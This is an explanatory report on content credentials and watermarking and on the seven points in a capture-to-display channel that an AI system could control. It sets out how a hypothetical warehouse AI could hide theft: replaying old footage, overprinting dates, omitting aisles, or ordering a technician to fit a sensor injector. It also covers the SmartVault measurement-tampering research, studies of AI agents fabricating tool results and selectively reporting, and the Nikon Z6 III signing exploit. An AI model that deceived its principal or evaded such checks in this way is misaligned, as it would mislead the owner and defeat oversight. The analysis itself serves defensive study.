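# Content provenance and watermarking when an AI system controls capture, storage or display

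## How content credentials and watermarks work

Content provenance is the record of which device or program made a digital file, when, and what changes followed. Two techniques provide most of this information today. A content credential is a signed record that accompanies a photograph, video or sound recording and lists its origin and edits. An invisible watermark is a faint signal within the picture or sound that the right software can detect. Camera makers, news agencies and AI companies use these techniques mainly to determine whether a camera took a picture or an AI model generated it.

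Content credentials and watermarks were designed to counter an outsider who tampers with a file somewhere between an honest source and an honest viewer. An AI system that operates the camera, holds the signing key, keeps the archive or controls the display has inside access. How much protection remains then depends on fairly small details, such as who holds which key and which program compares which numbers.

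### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function computes a short number from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and even the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody has published a way to construct two files that share one. Someone who keeps the hash of a photograph can therefore check later whether a file is identical to it, bit for bit. A different hash doesn't show how much the file has changed, because saving a JPEG again at slightly lower quality changes the hash as completely as painting a new building into the picture.

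A hash alone does not stop a forger who can replace both the file and the hash, but a digital signature can. The signer's software generates a private key, which the signer must keep secret, and a matching public key. It then computes a number, the signature, from the private key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key. A successful check therefore shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show who or what signed them, or whether there was a good reason to sign.

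A public key is only a long number, and a forger can publish one too, so certificates are used to link keys to names. A certificate is a short statement that a given public key belongs to a given firm or product, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vets applicants. A higher authority may vouch for this one in the same way, and the chain ends at a root certificate, or trust anchor, that the checking software already holds. The authorities whose certificates the software accepts make up its trust list. Web browsers use the same scheme to check that a bank's website is genuine.

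The main open standard for content credentials, developed by an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), builds on these parts without changing them. In a white paper on common objections, C2PA (2025) defends its use of X.509, the certificate format used on the web and in signed PDF files, as established practice for more than thirty years. C2PA keeps its own trust list, separate from the browsers' lists, and added it to the standard in version 2.0 in January 2024. Certificate authorities now join the list through a conformance programme. Under this programme, each certificate also records a security level, which reflects how well the product protects its signing key, among other things.

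### One photograph from camera to reader

When a reporter photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, a claim generator in the camera (the hardware or software that assembles credentials) writes a set of assertions, each a single statement about the file. In the C2PA specification's worked example, one assertion contains the camera's details and GPS position, another a thumbnail, and another a hash of the picture. The standard defines about twenty kinds of assertion, and makers can add their own. Only two are compulsory, the hard binding and an actions assertion, which here records that the camera created the image. The manifest records which assertions are the signer's own statements and which were gathered from elsewhere.

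The hard binding is the cryptographic hash that ties the record to these exact bytes. The finished record goes inside the JPEG, and a file cannot contain its own hash, so the C2PA hash skips the part of the file that holds the record. Anything in this gap can change without breaking the hash. The validator, the software that later checks the credential, therefore confirms that the gap is exactly as long as the record, so that nobody can hide other data in it. Under version 2.2 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the gap may also include older kinds of metadata, in which case the validator adds a note to its result.

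The camera then creates a claim, which lists the assertions and a hash of each. It signs the claim with its private key, attaches its certificate and writes the whole package, called the manifest, into the JPEG. C2PA's preferred plain term for the manifest is "content credential".

Different forgeries break the nesting at different points. Repainting the water line changes the picture data, so the hard binding no longer matches. Changing the GPS position leaves the picture data intact, but the GPS assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. Updating that hash to match breaks the signature. A forger can still remove the credential entirely, or re-sign the altered file with another key, but that key's certificate will not be the camera's.

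A manifest becomes invalid when the camera's certificate expires, unless it has a time-stamp. For this, an outside time-stamping authority signs a statement that the file and its manifest existed at a certain moment, and validators then check whether the certificate was valid at that moment rather than today. The claim generator can also attach a statement from the certificate authority that the certificate has not been revoked, as it would be if its key were stolen. C2PA lets a camera that was offline add both later, but it must add the time-stamp before the certificate expires.

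When an editor at the newspaper crops the picture, editing software that supports the standard validates the camera's manifest and records the result. It then writes a new manifest with its own signature and keeps the camera's manifest alongside it, as the history of an "ingredient". Later software has to rely on the recorded result because the uncropped original is usually no longer in the file, so, as C2PA explains in an introduction for general readers, its hash cannot be recomputed. If the editor uses a program that ignores the standard, the crop goes unrecorded. In C2PA's reading, the next compliant program to sign the file then implicitly vouches for the crop.

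### What a validator reports

C2PA defines three states for a manifest, each of which includes the one before it:

- A manifest is well-formed if it follows the format, contains only assertions that its type allows, and if every assertion and ingredient in it meets the rules for its kind.
- It is valid if, in addition, nothing in it has changed since signing, the signature fits the public key in the certificate, the signing time falls within the certificate's period of validity, and the validator has found no revocation.
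- It is trusted if, in addition, the certificate leads back to an authority on one of the validator's trust lists.

A file counts as a valid asset only if its manifest is valid or trusted and the bytes covered by the hard binding are unchanged. When the hard binding fails, the validator cannot determine whether somebody altered the picture or it has found the wrong manifest, and C2PA requires it to reject the manifest either way.

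Much of a manifest's practical value depends on whether it is trusted as well as valid. Anyone can generate a key pair, issue a correctly formatted certificate to an invented news agency and sign a picture with it. The signature verifies, and the manifest can count as valid, but it is not trusted because no authority on the list stands behind the certificate. C2PA's text is slightly inconsistent on this point. Under one clause, validators reject a claim outright when the chain of trust fails, which is hard to reconcile with a "valid" state that differs from "trusted" only in lacking that chain. The c2pa software library keeps the distinction and, according to docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, returns invalid, valid or trusted.

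"Trusted" refers only to the signer's identity. The signers on C2PA's list are hardware and software, such as cameras and editing programs, and the core standard leaves the identity of photographers and publishers to extensions. The result also depends on how the validator is configured, so two validators working correctly can give different results for the same file. Every validator must include C2PA's list, but it may accept other lists too, and a user may keep a private address book of signers to accept directly.

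### Watermarks, fingerprints and visible labels

Unlike a content credential, which is stored beside the picture data, an invisible watermark is part of the data itself. An encoder adds the watermark by making many tiny changes to the pixels, or to the waveform of a recording, and a detector later looks for those changes.

A simple textbook scheme shows the principle. Take a grey picture of a million pixels, each with a brightness x between 0 and 255. The owner of the watermark keeps a secret pattern w that assigns +1 to a random half of the pixels and −1 to the rest. The encoder adds the pattern to the picture, so that each pixel becomes x + w, a change of one brightness step, which nobody will notice. The detector multiplies every pixel of the picture in front of it by the matching value of w and takes the average:

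score = average of (x + w) · w = average of (x · w) + 1

The secret pattern is unrelated to the picture, so the pixels it weights positively nearly cancel those it weights negatively, and the average of x · w stays close to zero. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50, that average typically differs from zero by about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. A marked picture therefore scores near 1 and an unmarked one near 0, a gap of twenty standard deviations. The detector reports a watermark if the score exceeds a threshold between these two values. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more watermarks.

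Cropping or resizing defeats this scheme because the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. Most current systems replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks, an encoder and a detector. Developers train the two together, compressing, cropping and recolouring the pictures during training. Google DeepMind's SynthID for images works this way. The signal can simply indicate that a particular company's model made the picture, or it can carry a short message such as a serial number.

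Anyone can check a signature, because publishing the public key doesn't help anyone forge signatures. Detecting an invisible watermark, however, usually requires the secret pattern or the trained model, and having either makes it easier to remove or imitate the mark. Companies therefore tend to keep the detector private and offer checks as a service.

Fingerprints and visible labels are easily mistaken for invisible watermarks. Software computes a fingerprint from features already in the picture and adds nothing to the file. For example, it can shrink the picture to a grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then record which pixel is brighter in each neighbouring pair in a row. This gives 64 bits, which are nearly the same for near copies of a picture, whereas a cryptographic hash is designed to avoid such similarity. A fingerprint is useful only to someone with a database of known pictures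 to compare it with. People can read a visible label, such as a logo or the words "AI-generated" in a corner, without any software, but anyone can also crop it out or add it to a picture where it does not belong.

### Soft binding

Content credentials are easily lost. A screenshot does not preserve them, and some social media platforms remove them on upload. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* lists protection against this loss as one of the selling points of Sony's new Camera Verify. C2PA's own remedy is the soft binding, a watermark or fingerprint used to find a lost credential.

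Suppose the reporter's picture also carries a watermark with an identifier, and the newspaper has put a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A platform then recompresses the picture and drops the manifest. The reader's software decodes the identifier from the pixels and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. A fingerprint works the same way, except that the software searches for the closest match. C2PA calls a credential with this sort of backup "durable".

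A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one that stayed attached to its picture. Recompression has changed the picture's bytes, so the manifest's hard binding no longer matches the displayed copy. The signed record of some original is intact, but only the watermark or fingerprint connects that original to the copy. A fingerprint may match a near duplicate with one important detail altered, and someone may have copied the watermark from another picture. The repository's operator also chooses which record to return.

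### Provenance, authenticity and truth

C2PA says that content credentials make no judgment on whether provenance data is "true". Validation establishes only that the record is well-formed and free from tampering, that it belongs to the file, and that its signer appears on a known list.

Provenance is a file's history, such as which camera took a picture and which editing program it later went through. That history can be accurate but incomplete, as when a crop goes unrecorded.

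C2PA calls a file authentic if one can verify cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the file or its manifest. An authentic file can still show a scene that never took place. For example, an AI company can generate a picture of a fictional flood and sign a manifest that names an AI model as the source. The picture is authentic because the file and manifest are exactly as the company left them.

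Content credentials don't establish whether the claims in a video are true. In one of C2PA's examples, Alice sends Bob a video with alarming allegations. Bob's software can establish that nobody has modified the video since it was signed, that a trusted implementation signed it, and which publisher the record names. Bob still has to find out some other way whether the allegations are correct, and the publisher's reputation will probably matter more than the signature.

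The record can also be wrong without any tampering. Canon warns in the announcement of its system for newsrooms that the capture date comes from the camera's internal clock and may not match the actual date. If the clock is set to the wrong year, the camera signs the wrong year, and a validator can still report the manifest as trusted. The lack of a credential does not prove much either. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without one begins with "Maybe", because adding provenance is optional.

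### Deployment in late 2026

Adoption is broad but uneven, and the counts vary. C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of content credentials. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that the coalition had over 500 companies, so the larger figure presumably includes organizations with much looser ties to it.

The Pixel 10 phone added content credentials to Google's camera app and Google Photos, backed by a dedicated security chip, the Titan M2 (Google, 2025). Camera makers offered credentials to the press first. Canon scheduled its newsroom system for May 2026, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with two models, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II. Reuters tested the cameras beforehand and found that they reliably generated authenticated provenance data. Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers on 2 December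 2026. According to Digital Camera World, they also need a licence, which costs $24.99 a year in the United States, before the camera will embed credentials. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) covers still pictures but not video.

Google's SynthID watermark has spread to other companies' AI generators. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026, and Apple announced in June that iOS 27 would use it to mark AI-generated photos. Google has added SynthID checks to its Gemini assistant, its search engine and the Chrome browser. According to Apple, as reported in TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026), the mark survives resizing, format conversion and screenshots.

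Apple has built its own system for photographs from the camera, called Apple Reference Image, an opt-in mode of the iPhone 18 Pro that appeared on 9 September 2026. *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (iClarified, 2026) reports that a new sensor in the main camera signs the pixel data at the moment of capture. Apple's servers develop that data into a reference picture, which the Photos app shows beside the ordinary one. Apple promises that such an image is a real photograph from a real iPhone sensor in a specific period of time. According to Mendes (2026), in *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro’s new Reference Image camera mode*, Apple believes C2PA and similar standards help but can still be compromised. Before the launch, 9to5Mac had described Apple as taking a separate approach, in which photographs would be verified by uploading them to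 an Apple server. Someone checking a photograph at the end of 2026 may therefore have to consult C2PA's trust list for one phone and Apple for another.

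## The parts of the channel that an AI system can control

A woman in Rotterdam owns 4,000 crates of machine parts, stored in a warehouse a thousand kilometres away that she never visits. An AI system runs the warehouse's cameras, stores the recordings and fills the dashboard she uses to check her stock every morning. The cameras sign their footage, and the dashboard shows a badge when the content credentials are valid. She is the system's principal, the person it acts for and who relies on its reports. The channel is everything between the crates and her belief about them: capture, signing, storage, selection, checking and display.

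### The attacker in the standard's threat model

C2PA's Security Considerations, a companion document to the standard, describes attackers who can copy any public file together with its manifest, try out editing software as a typical user would, and publish to a large audience, for example on social media. These attackers do not have the private keys of claim generators or time-stamping authorities, but they may try to obtain them by exploiting flaws.

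C2PA considers attacks on the validator as a component of, say, a web browser to be in scope. It considers compromise of the validation logic by routes unrelated to C2PA to be out of scope, such as when an intruder escapes the browser's sandbox or takes over the whole computer, because the intruder has to defeat the security of the browser or the machine. This is a sensible limit for a file format, because no signature scheme can protect a reader whose computer displays whatever an intruder chooses.

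The document's assumption that attackers have no keys is shakier. Shostack + Friends' *C2PA Threat Modeling*, a mostly favourable review, points out that one of the listed threats, a forger with a stolen signing key, violates this assumption. The reviewer would also have liked a list of the dangers that C2PA accepts.

C2PA considers what happens if a signing key is stolen. The thief can attach valid manifests to any file until the certificate authority revokes the certificate and validators receive the revocation, but cannot impersonate other signers. C2PA recommends keeping keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key, but warns that this only prevents copying. Anyone who controls a computer with permission to send requests to the module can still have content signed. A forger can therefore sign content even if the assumption that keys are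 not stolen holds.

According to C2PA, a computer that an attacker controls "can no longer be trusted for any function". The attacker in that scenario gains control through a software bug, whereas the warehouse system has control of the dashboard because the owner granted it when she installed the system.

### Seven positions

An AI system can control up to seven parts of a channel like this one. The warehouse system operates the sensors, controls the archive and the screen, and selects the clips. Whether it can also sign depends on how the installer set up the cameras.

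| Position | What the AI system can change | Effect on the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Where a camera points and when it records; with access to the electronics, also what data reach the signing chip | Aiming a camera breaks none, since any ordinary user may do it. C2PA lists data injected behind the lens as an attack on hardware |
| Signing key | Which files and statements carry the camera's signature | Removes the assumption that attackers lack private keys, in effect if not to the letter |
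| Generator | Whether synthetic footage carries a watermark or an assertion that a model made it | Removes the assumption that attackers meet such software only as typical users |
| Archive | Which recordings survive, and which one a search returns | Removes none. C2PA makes changes to a manifest detectable but does not prevent its complete removal |
| Selection | Which of many genuine clips the owner sees | Removes none, since every file validates |
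| Detector | The answer to the question whether a file carries a watermark | Removes none, since the stated assumptions do not cover watermark detectors |
| Screen | The picture and the verdict that the owner sees | Puts the AI system where only an out-of-scope attacker could otherwise be, in control of the machine that runs the validator |

An AI system that controls the signing key or the screen most directly violates C2PA's assumptions. Control of the archive or of the selection leaves those assumptions intact, but the owner is still exposed, because C2PA protects the provenance of files and she wants to know what is happening in her building. If the system leaves aisle 7 out of its reports for a month, nobody has altered a file and a validator has nothing to detect.

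An AI system that controls more than one part of the channel can also use one part to hide tampering in another. Suppose that the crates disappear on Wednesday, and on Thursday the system replays Tuesday's footage. If the system controls only the archive, this is risky, because if the camera obtained a time-stamp from an outside authority, anyone who opens the file can see that it existed on Tuesday. If the system also controls the screen, it can print Thursday's date over the picture and never offer the viewer the file.

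An AI system can have more or less control at each position. A system that can only start and stop a camera has far less power than one that can rewrite its firmware. Some cameras are a weak starting point even without an AI system involved. Writing for Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that high-confidence results are not feasible from conventional offline devices.

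### Deception, misuse and error

A dashboard that shows full shelves in an empty warehouse can have different causes. The AI system may be deceptive, meaning that it chooses actions because they leave the owner with a false belief, without anyone telling it to. Its operator may be using it to deceive the owner. For example, the logistics firm that leases the system to the owner may have sold the crates and configured the dashboard to hide the sale. Or the system may make a mistake, such as counting the crates in yesterday's last frame and reporting them as today's because the camera has frozen.

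A validator returns the same result in all three cases. They differ in which other checks help.

Errors do not change in response to checks, so if the owner asks a neighbour to count the crates on a random day, a frozen camera is as likely to be frozen on that day as on any other. A deceptive system that learns of the visit could report the loss that morning and return to false reports when the visits stop. A person who misuses the system has powers that the software may lack, such as a key to the building or the money to bribe the neighbour, but can also be identified, held to a contract and penalised in court.

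C2PA's threat model fits misuse best, because its attackers are people with a purpose. In one scenario, which is close to the logistics firm's position, an attacker uses a legitimate claim generator to sign misleading statements, for instance by slipping an identity assertion into a camera's signing process so that the camera maker appears to have verified it. C2PA advises signing services to check where each request comes from and to refuse unexpected types of assertion. That advice does little against error, because the frozen camera's request comes from the right device and contains the usual assertions.

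### The SmartVault and measurement tampering

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI safety report for the Alignment Research Center, described a case similar to the warehouse before most of today's content credentials existed. In a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, an AI system uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. A trained model predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for the actions that lead to the best-looking footage.

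Nothing in this loop measures the diamond itself, so a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can score as well as one that stops the thief. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the report's illustration, in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera. A content credential would not help here, because the camera would correctly sign its footage of the screen.

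The SmartVault also blurs the line between deception and error, because its search procedure doesn't have to aim to fool anyone to select a plan that does. This can happen if footage of a safe diamond scores well and some of the plans the search can find produce that footage when the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues favour setting up many independent sensors but are unwilling to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat all the sensors together. They also think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. They would rather get this information from the predictor. To predict footage of a diamond that is no longer there, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering, so a "reporter" trained on its internal state might answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

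Two kinds of reporter fit the training data equally well. One translates the predictor's internal state into an honest answer. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The training answers come from cases where the trainers can see for themselves what happened, and in those cases the two reporters agree. They give different answers when tampering is too subtle for people to notice. The warehouse owner would face the same problem if she asked her system whether the crates were still there and could train it only on answers she had checked against the dashboard.

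Her position is worse in one respect, because the warehouse system can leave the camera alone and change the footage afterwards. The SmartVault has to put something misleading in front of the camera, such as a fake diamond or a well-placed screen, and whatever the camera records reaches the viewer unaltered.

A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), asks instead whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber matched the copy to the original. A method that could explain the model's predictions might flag the difference, but the Center did not yet have an adequate definition of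 "explanation".

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into one that researchers could test. The paper defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements at once to make it look as if a good outcome was achieved when it was not. One of its four datasets represents the vault in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, lets a "protector" and a "robber" act on the list, and then takes three measurements: the greatest shine among the objects, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two measurements so that they always pass. The robber's code then removes the diamond, and all three measurements still pass.

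The detection methods start from a language model trained to predict the measurements, and search its internal state for a signal that separates real diamonds from faked ones. They get true labels only for simple programs without tampering. One method learns from programs whose measurements disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering may fake a diamond's shine but not its hardness. On most datasets, some methods beat simple baselines but fell short of the ceiling, a model trained on the true answers. On the dataset closest to everyday programming, where the task is to tell correct functions from wrong ones that pass their tests, the simple baselines did better than the new methods. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the vault programs, saying in their text that every method falls well below the ceiling but in their summary that four methods come close to it.

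They worked with small models, of at most seven billion parameters, and with tampering they had added to the data themselves. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in the later paper *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a wide range of detectors and found that some discriminate very well on some tasks but none works across all models and tasks. They think such detectors may be good enough where little is at stake. All of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which a customer who leases a warehouse system will rarely have.

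### Observed fabrication by AI agents

The SmartVault is a thought experiment, but there is now a good deal of evidence that AI agents present false results to their users. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in controlled ways. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 5.5% to 25.9% of the time, depending on the model.

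The kind of failure affected how often agents fabricated answers more than the choice of model did. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agents mostly reported that they had no answer, but fabricated one in 15% of runs. When a tool returned partial data that looked complete, they fabricated an answer in 38% of runs. In one such case, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once.

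*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) shows that when a tool reported success but returned no value, agents made one up in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on their instructions. When the tool reported a server error or a time-out, they did so in about 1% of cases or none. In the warehouse, a camera that fails with an error message is therefore much less dangerous than one that sends a blank frame marked "OK".

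These experiments used smaller or cheaper models than the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages will not apply to those stronger models. More capable models also do not reliably fabricate less. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed nearly as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

Most of these fabrications are errors rather than deliberate deception. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) traces many invented results partly to the software around the model. Models wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool.

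*PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce published physics papers, reports two further findings that come closer to false records. When agents ran into trouble with a simulation, some wrote output files in the right format but with made-up data. In one task, the scripts for the figures skipped the simulation and drew curves from a formula with hard-coded constants, although the instructions prohibited this.

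Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined research papers written by AI agents for a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 submissions had passed an integrity check. They traced 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A check that a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. The warehouse equivalent is genuine footage of aisle 3 labelled "aisle 7", which would also pass an authenticity check.

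Deliberate misreporting is harder to establish. The best candidate is a case from Owen's InnovationEval, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite. Agents ran many near-identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed that they had selected it, although their transcripts show awareness of the selection.

None of these experiments involved cameras, content credentials or watermarks. The false statements were in answers, data files and papers, so they are evidence about false provenance only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly direct, because an automatic signing service that received the made-up physics data would have produced a false record with a valid signature.

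### Systems that hold only one or two positions

Arguably, the warehouse is an extreme case and most deployed AI systems hold only one or two of the seven positions. An image generator can leave out its watermark, but it does not control the reader's screen. A program that picks out suspicious clips for a security guard controls the selection, but the camera maker keeps the signing keys and the guard can still open the full recording. When other parties hold the other positions, much of the ordinary protection remains.

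This is probably right for most systems today, but the number of positions a system controls is a poor measure of the risk. A system that controls only the screen can deceive an owner who never looks at anything else, and one that only selects what she sees can deceive her if she never opens the archive. Yet a system with five positions has little power over a fact that she can check by telephoning the neighbour. Systems also tend to accumulate positions because it is convenient. Once a system runs the cameras, it is easy to have it sort the recordings too, and then write the morning summary.

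It matters more whether the owner can bypass the AI system. If she could download the signed files straight from the cameras to her own phone, she could check them there instead of relying on a dashboard badge that might be false, though the AI system would still decide where the cameras point.

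## Camera-signed capture and the path from sensor to signature

Suppose the warehouse owner does download the signed files straight from the cameras, and every signature verifies. She knows that a device with access to a particular private key signed these exact bytes, except any that the credential excludes from its hash. The signature alone does not prove that the bytes began as light on that camera's sensor, because the camera signs last and the signature covers whatever the earlier steps produced.

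### From light to signature

Light passes through the lens onto the image sensor, a chip with millions of cells that each convert brightness into a number. That light can come from a substitute for the real scene, like the screen in front of the SmartVault's camera.

The numbers then travel over a short link to the image signal processor, the chip or part of a chip that turns them into a picture. Most devices use a standard link called MIPI CSI-2. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that this link has no encryption or authentication in its standard form, so the processor accepts any signal in the right format as coming from its own sensor. Shops sell adapters that convert a computer's video output into this format. Someone who opened the housing could replace the sensor with a video player, and the camera would sign the video. An AI system that works only through software cannot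 rewire a camera, but it could send a technician a work order to fit the video player, described as a replacement part.

The owner has to trust the maker's firmware in the image processor. The processor reduces noise, adjusts brightness and often merges several frames into one. Altered firmware could also remove a crate or add one. No later check would reveal this, because the camera computes the hard binding from the processor's output.

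The finished picture stays in memory until the claim generator reads it. In some shooting modes, earlier frames are also stored on the memory card, which anyone can remove and write to. Any program that can write to the memory holding a picture can replace it with another, unless the claim generator can check that the picture came from the camera.

On a phone, the claim generator is usually part of the camera app. A substitute app with permission to use the signing key could attach a false description to a genuine picture.

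The last element is the signing key, and a forger who copies it no longer needs the camera. In 2010 and 2011 the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. Jang recounts that this compromised both makers' entire image authentication systems. Newer designs use a security chip to prevent such copying, but the chip still signs whatever hash the claim generator gives it.

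### The Nikon Z6 III

The best-documented failure on this path happened in the camera's memory. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that made the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera, the first Nikon product to support the company's C2PA-compatible Authenticity Service. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and for creators whose work requires a high level of trust. About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer with access to two of the cameras, got one of them to sign a picture it had not taken.

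The fault was in the multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one JPEG and can use a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) from the memory card as one of them. The camera accepted any valid Z6 III raw file, including one from a different camera without credentials, and signed the result. In Horshack's first demonstration, the other camera photographed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and the first camera signed a picture showing them. The picture passed the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes C2PA. In a report published by Nikon Rumors as *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, Horshack predicted that the fault would also let the camera sign AI-generated pictures.

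Horshack proved this within weeks. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner with Google's Gemini and wrote software to convert it to Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed the converted file. The image was a direct digital copy, without the loss that comes from photographing a screen. The colours were wrong only because Horshack had not finished the colour conversion.

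Horshack exploited a failure of input checking, which means verifying that data entering a program match the program's assumptions about them. The signing software in effect treated every finished picture as captured entirely by the camera, although one shooting mode could bring in material from outside. Horshack did not break any cryptography. The hash matched the file, the signature was genuine, and the key never had to leave the camera.

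PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* notes that Nikon described the function as a beta and suggests that the camera should refuse unsigned frames in this mode. Horshack's simpler remedy was to stop signing multiple exposures. The C2PA format offers another option, since it treats a picture assembled from other pictures as a composed asset and lists the parts as ingredients. The camera could have signed the blend and listed the stored file as an ingredient with no credentials.

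In *Content Inauthentication*, Zsystemuser calls the trick convoluted and thinks most people would not attempt it, but argues that such a system has to withstand unusual cases too. That is especially true where software operates the camera, because an AI system that can write to the memory card and choose the shooting mode could carry out a convoluted sequence of steps almost as easily as a simple one.

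Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September 2025 and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could continue signing until they next synchronised with Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate. An owner could therefore keep signing forgeries by keeping the camera offline.

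Later that month Nikon emailed registered users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Photographers who had used the camera honestly also lost their proof of provenance. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025. It had probably taken effect earlier, because PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* reported in September that Horshack's pictures failed validation when the software was made to check for revocation. The available tools did not check by default, and some validators still accepted a revoked Nikon certificate in 2026.

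The service still appears to be suspended. Nikon promised to announce its return. In May 2026, *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein*, in the German magazine DOCMA, described Nikon as still working on authenticity functions. Firmware 2.01, released in autumn 2026, corrects faults in exposure, autofocus and continuous shooting, but What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* does not mention content credentials in its list of changes.

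### Remote attestation and the Pixel 10

Nikon could not immediately stop cameras that were offline. Google's Pixel 10 must pass a check before it receives a certificate. The check uses remote attestation, which lets a distant computer find out what software a device is running. As the device starts up, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. Hardware that the operating system cannot alter then signs the hashes. If someone has modified the operating system, its hash changes, and the distant computer can reject the device.

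Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google applies this to photographs. The phone generates a key pair inside its Titan M2 security chip and asks Google's certificate authority for a certificate. Before issuing one, the authority uses the attestation to check that:

- the request comes from a genuine phone that started up in an approved version of Android, and how recent its security patches are;
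- the app that asked for the key is a registered one, identified by its package name and its developer's certificate;
- the security chip generated the private key and stores it.

The authority learns what kind of device is making the request, but not who owns it. Each key signs only one photograph, so nobody can use the keys to link two pictures to the same phone. This protects photographers who publish some pictures anonymously, but it also prevents an investigator who finds one forged picture from using its key to find others from the same phone.

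Lynch and Hanna also address how to date pictures taken offline. The phone has a second clock, which the user cannot set, in a secure part of the main processor. The phone synchronises this clock while online and keeps it running afterwards, as long as the phone stays switched on, so it can time-stamp photographs without a connection. However, the date no longer comes from an outside party, so anyone who broke into the secure part of the phone might be able to forge the date as well as the signature.

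C2PA calls the security level in a certificate its assurance level. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says this level expresses how confident one can be that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. There are currently two levels. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, describes level 1's requirements as more flexible and level 2's as more rigorous. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product, but a particular certificate may have a lower one. The Pixel's camera app reached level 2.

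A validator can read the level, but readers benefit only if it shows them the difference between levels. Young and colleagues recommend that validation tools present credentials from low-security devices in a way that discourages overreliance. The level itself also deserves some caution, because Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without examining source code or how the products work in practice.

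Level 2 would probably not have prevented the Nikon fault. Attestation can establish that a camera is genuine and runs the maker's official firmware, and both were true of Horshack's camera. The camera was also designed to load raw files from the card. Attestation does not show that the software is free of mistakes, and Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the app and the operating system. The timing of the check leaves another gap. Google's authority examines the phone when it requests a certificate, and a phone that can sign offline presumably has to obtain certificates in advance. An intruder who took control of the phone afterwards could use those certificates until they ran out.

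Golaszewski and colleagues found that the Pixel 10 Pro also stores the GPS position in a part of the file that the hash skips. When they changed the position in a signed photograph, a conforming validator displayed the false location without reporting any tampering, so a valid signature on a Pixel photograph is not evidence that its location is correct. C2PA allows such gaps so that people can remove private details after signing. The researchers argue that additional signatures would serve the same purpose without letting anyone insert a new location.

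### Protecting the link between sensor and signer

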